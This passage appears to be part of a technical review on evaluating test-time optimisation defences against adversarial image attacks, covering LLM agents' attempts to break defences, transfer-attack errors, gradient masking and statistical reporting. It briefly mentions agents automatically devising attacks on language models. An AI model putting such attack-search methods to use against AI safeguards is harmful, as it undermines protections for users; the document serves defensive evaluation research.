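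AI agents can write such code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of 51 real defence implementations and 24 simplified ones from a course. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code, breaking 11 of 51.

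The agents worked in four stages, and most of their failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and made 22 differentiable. It carried out a successful single-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. In one case it gave a non-differentiable operation a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. Comparing that gradient with measured slopes would have revealed the error immediately. When gradients were obfuscated, the agent never found the right fix.

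Several of the real defences optimise at test time. The table compares the lowest accuracy that any agent reached with the results of Croce and colleagues, who are human experts. The underlying classifiers may differ between the two studies.

| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, eleven search radii | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Qian and colleagues, one-step purifier | 91.3% | 64.4% | 12.6% |
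| Yoon and colleagues, ten-step denoising | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Mao and colleagues, contrastive purifier | 88.9% | 89.5% | 58.4% |

The agents broke only the first defence, and their attacks had no effect on the last two. The experts' attack on Mao and colleagues' defence would also have counted as a failure, because that defence uses an adversarially trained classifier and kept more than half its clean accuracy. So would the experts' attack on the neural-ODE defence, which left 52.2% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the best agent. For defences like these, the remaining accuracy is more informative than the number of successful attacks.

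Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much. But the agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and improved algorithms for attacking language models, and the resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every evaluation of a defence should include at least this kind of automated search. No one appears to have published a comparable test on image defences that optimise at inference time.

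## Measuring what the defence adds to the model beneath it

The accuracy a defence keeps under attack includes any robustness its static model already had. The anti-adversary defence kept 66.6% accuracy under the RayS attack, but the static model alone kept the same accuracy, so the defence added nothing. A defence's contribution is the difference between its accuracy and the static model's when both face equally strong attacks.

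It is hard to attack a defence and the static model beneath it with equal strength. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports attacks on one static CIFAR-10 model with several versions of APGD. The model's accuracy was 70.28% with the cross-entropy loss, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR, which took seven times as long. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the same choice moved accuracy from 37.43% to 31.28%. An evaluator who ran the slow attack on the static model and the fast one on the defence could report a gain of three to six points for a defence that does nothing. A hybrid that starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.67% in the same time as the fast attacks, so it is useful for evaluating slow defences.

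An evaluator can't always run the same attacks on the defended model and the static model beneath it, because BPDA and EoT have no purpose on an ordinary network. The evaluator can use the strongest available attack on each model, and also test the defence against every perturbation computed on the static model. Any remaining error probably makes the defence look better than it is, since attacks on static models are much better developed.

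### Transferring perturbations from the static model

A transfer attack on the defence takes little compute, because the attacker generates the perturbations on the static model and runs the inner optimisation only to check the result. Croce and colleagues put it first in their recommendations. It is easy to get wrong, because AutoAttack by default returns the clean image when it fails, as it did in the tests of hedge defence. It also returns the clean image when the model already mislabels it.

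In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) pass a classifier's features through a differential equation before the final layer. They train the equation so that the features lie near stable equilibrium points, where small disturbances should die away. They reported that adding this layer to an adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%.

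Croce and colleagues tried two kinds of transferred perturbation on 1,000 images. For the second kind, they ran 100 steps of APGD with three losses on every image, and tested the resulting perturbations on the defence whether or not they had fooled the static model.

| Budget | Static model, AutoAttack | With the ODE layer, transferred AutoAttack | With the ODE layer, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
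| 8/255, maximum norm | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| 0.5, Euclidean | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The static model labels about 85% of clean images correctly and 54% under attack, so AutoAttack returns perturbed images for only about 31% of the test set and clean images for the rest. The defence gets nearly all of the 54% right because those images are unperturbed, so its score can hardly fall below the static model's, and every perturbed image it happens to correct counts as a gain. The perturbed images are also easy to correct, because AutoAttack doesn't go on to increase the model's confidence in the wrong label once the prediction has changed.

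The same thing happened with a larger classifier. Its accuracy was 66.56% without the ODE layer, and Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% with it. Transferred APGD reduced the accuracy with the layer to 65.02%, and also counting AutoAttack's successes reduced it to 64.20%.

Kang and colleagues' own results showed signs of gradient masking. On the smaller static model, targeted APGD, which uses gradients, did more damage (53.70% accuracy) than Square, which doesn't (59.12%), as is normal. With the ODE layer, Square did more damage (62.21%) than targeted APGD (64.15%), and FAB barely worked (82.92%). In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, solving the equation over an interval of 8 units instead of 5 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.87% to 78.80%, but changed accuracy on clean images and under Square by less than a point. The longer solve had probably spoiled the gradient without much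 effect on the predictions. Kang and colleagues acknowledged possible gradient masking after perturbations from a network without an ODE did more damage than direct attacks.

A transfer attack is still insufficient after this error is corrected. Mao and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 67.79% for their contrastive purifier under AutoAttack and 64.64% under plain PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so its figure should have been lower, but the clean images raised it. When Croce and colleagues transferred the perturbations with the highest loss instead, the purifier still seemed to add 4.5 points to the static model's 59.4%. That gain disappeared when they attacked the full defence. It also disappeared under transfer when they drew the purifier's comparison images from a separate set rather than from the attacked batch.

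*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial images computed against one diffusion purifier also fool others, including DiffPure. An older purifier may be a better source of perturbations for testing a new one than the static model is, because perturbations computed against it have already had to survive purification.

### Nine defences and their static models

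Croce and colleagues made this comparison for nine defences, using transfer, ordinary backpropagation, BPDA or RayS depending on the defence. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255. The last column gives prediction time as a multiple of the static model's.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Difference in points | Time |
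|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 | 2× |
| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| One-step purifier | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 | 4× |
| Purifier with eleven search radii | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 | 518× |
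| Closed-loop control | about 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 | 59× |
| Ten-step denoising | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 | 176× |

The first five defences use a static model that is already robust. None of them improved on it, and four scored lower. The smallest deficits are within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defences added nothing than that all four did harm. AID-Purifier's deficit is too large for sampling error to explain.

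The other four start from classifiers with little or no robustness, and three of them gained four to six points. Ten-step denoising gained much more, but the adversarially trained models in the first five rows keep 49% to 67% without any search. The gain over the static model makes a defence look better than it is when that model starts at zero, so developers should also test their defence on a robust classifier.

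Another way to use the extra computing time is to run a larger static model. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested two networks of different sizes with the same kind of adversarial training. Under targeted APGD, the smaller one kept 67.29% accuracy and the larger one 70.73%, a gain of 3.4 points. The larger one took five times as long to attack, so it probably takes about five times as long to run. The first five defences each gained less, at 2 to 407 times the static model's running time.

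Croce and colleagues write that their results "do not challenge the whole idea" and that they still expect test-time adaptation could bring significant gains. That seems fair, since the nine failures show that these particular objectives don't separate attacked images from clean ones well enough, and a better objective might. But a developer who claims to have found one can no longer expect readers to accept results from a transfer attack as evidence.

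### Reporting the result

An image should count as robust only if the defence labels it correctly under every attack, including transferred and gradient-free ones. The results of Kang and colleagues show why the single best attack isn't enough. Their static model's accuracy was 53.70% under the best attack and 53.69% under all four together, so the other three added almost nothing. With the ODE layer, accuracy was 62.21% under the best attack but 57.76% under all four. When attacks break different images like this, each is missing many that it could have broken, and a fifth attack might well lower the figure again.

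For a randomised defence, the evaluator has to first choose the worst perturbation for each image and then score it on fresh runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* does this with three perturbations per web page.

Error bars need a label saying which source of variation they cover. Croce and colleagues report 33.7% ± 0.54 for ten-step denoising, where ±0.54 is the spread over five runs of the defence on the same attacked images. Choosing a different 1,000 test images would typically move the result by about 1.5 points, nearly three times as much. The attack's random starts add further variation, which can be measured only by repeating the attack.

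The larger the effect, the fewer images a test needs to detect it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses only 60 pages for its adaptive attack on JPEG compression, a simple defence with no search. Accuracy fell from 40.0% (95% interval 28.3 to 51.7) to 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7). The intervals are wide, but the drop is large enough that they don't overlap.

Measuring accuracy at a single perturbation budget can hide a broken attack. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested a purifier on a dataset of car photographs and found it apparently more robust at 4/255 than at 2/255. They first attributed this to random sampling, and later traced it to the missing second derivatives in their attack. The comparison with the static model should also cover several budgets. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* plans such a comparison, with and without its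 defence, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

The results also depend on the type of attack budget. Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.27% for TARO-2 under the maximum norm but 69.21% under a Euclidean budget of 0.5. One adversarially trained model in their comparison keeps 85.05% under the same Euclidean budget. Adding a penalty for disagreement between noise levels to the purifier's objective raised TARO-2's Euclidean figure to 88.99%.

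A report should also show how hard the attacker tried by giving each attack's loss, number of steps and restarts, random draws per step and total computing time, for both the defence and the static model. Accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps is more informative than the final accuracy alone. If the defence's accuracy is still falling where the static model's has levelled off, a longer attack would remove some of the measured gain.

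### A gain of two points on 1,000 images

Suppose a static model labels 540 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and the defence labels 560 correctly. If the two tests used different images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the gain would run from −2.4 to +6.4 points, which includes zero, so the result would not be evidence of a gain. At the same accuracies, each model would need to be tested on nearly 5,000 images for the interval to exclude zero.

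Testing both models on the same images can do much better, because only the images on which they differ matter. The defence must be right on 20 more of these images than the static model, but that can happen in different ways:

| Only the defence is right | Only the static model is right | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 images | 10 images | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| 110 images | 90 images | −0.8 to 4.8 points |

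The gain in the first row is distinguishable from noise, unlike the gain in the second. Under McNemar's test, a lead of 20 images is significant at the 5% level if the models differ on no more than about 104 images. The evaluator therefore has to publish both counts, or the results for each image. A random purifier that changes every image is more likely to produce a result like the one in the second row.

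Published gains can be small. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that its purifier improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.15 points under AutoAttack and 2.54 under BPDA with EoT. These figures match 11/512 and 13/512 to two decimals, so the test probably used 512 images. A lead of 11 images is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two methods' results differ on at most about 31 images.

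These calculations do not account for a weak attack. In the first row, a better attack that broke 20 more images on the defence and none on the static model would erase the whole gain. Changing the loss alone moved one static model's accuracy by three points, or 30 images in 1,000. A significant gain of two points is therefore a reason to test the defence with stronger attacks.

### Whether a slow defence also slows the attacker

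Croce and colleagues suggest that the long running time could become an advantage if it imposes even more computation on the attacker. Slowness alone doesn't do this, because an attack with 1,000 steps takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a prediction, plus the backward passes, however fast the prediction is. A defence that is 407 times slower therefore multiplies the work of both sides by 407.

The defender also has to run the search on every harmless image. If a service labels a million images a day with the contrastive purifier, and an attacker uses 1,000 runs of the purifier on one image, the defender does a thousand times as much work that day as the attacker. The attacker can often avoid the full search by computing perturbations on the static model or on a copy of the purifier that runs fewer search steps.

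Randomness can make a defence take much more computation to attack. The attack on ten-step denoising used 2,000 gradients per image, about 20 times as many as a 100-step attack on a deterministic model, on top of the extra time each prediction takes. This is a burden for someone who must attack many images or pay for each query. It belongs in a separate figure, such as the computing time needed to break half of the images, because counting it as robust accuracy would mean limiting the attacker's computing time without saying so.

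Some newer purifiers are slower than any of the nine. Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure took 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, over 6,000 times as long as plain CLIP. CLIPure-Cos, one of their own two purifiers, took only 1.14 times as long as CLIP.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

No inference-time optimisation defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept its gain under an independent attack. Both versions of CLIPure fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives, and its developers have also published a correction.

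In the correction, Zhang and colleagues ran Square, a gradient-free attack, on 13 datasets with perturbations of up to 8/255. CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.56% accuracy under attack, and plain CLIP averaged 3.61%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the purifier takes ten very large steps, each at right angles to the current embedding, which together leave the embedding pointing in nearly its original direction. CLIPure-Cos therefore makes almost the same predictions as CLIP, and a single comparison under a gradient-free attack would have revealed this before publication.

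The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model and kept 59.30% accuracy in the same test, but only 0.1% under BPDA. A large gain over the static model under Square alone therefore does not prove robustness. The test also included two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which kept less than 5% accuracy. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5%, the same as CLIPure-Cos's, but the paper elsewhere reports 77.7% and 79.6% for them. The test may have loaded the wrong weights, which would make CLIPure-Diff's lead over them meaningless.

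TTC, the 2025 counterattack defence for CLIP, lost nearly all its accuracy when Su and Balogh attacked it. The only adaptive test of SAFER comes from its developers. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* reports that when the attack averaged gradients over eight random views, SAFER kept a small advantage over the same system without it, far smaller than its advantage under transferred perturbations.

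The remaining claims have not yet been tested independently. Hoang and colleagues report that, under their own 20-step BPDA attack, PurSAMERE reaches 69.08% and the best earlier purifier 39.16%. PurSAMERE is deterministic once its noise is fixed, so it would be straightforward to run the Square and RayS attacks on it. The high figures for AAOpt and TARO come from Wesego and Rooshenas, who developed both. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes difficulties in attacking purifiers that compress an image and rebuild a realistic version of it, but those purifiers run no search at test time.

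Older purifiers have done somewhat better. DiffPure kept 42.75% accuracy under attack in tests by Du and colleagues, and ScoreOpt kept 64.96% in tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, both with classifiers that score 0% on their own. These gains are real unless a stronger attack removes them. TARO's published CIFAR-10 tests also use classifiers without adversarial training. Attacking a robust classifier with and without TARO in front of it would show whether purification can add to the robustness that adversarial training already provides.
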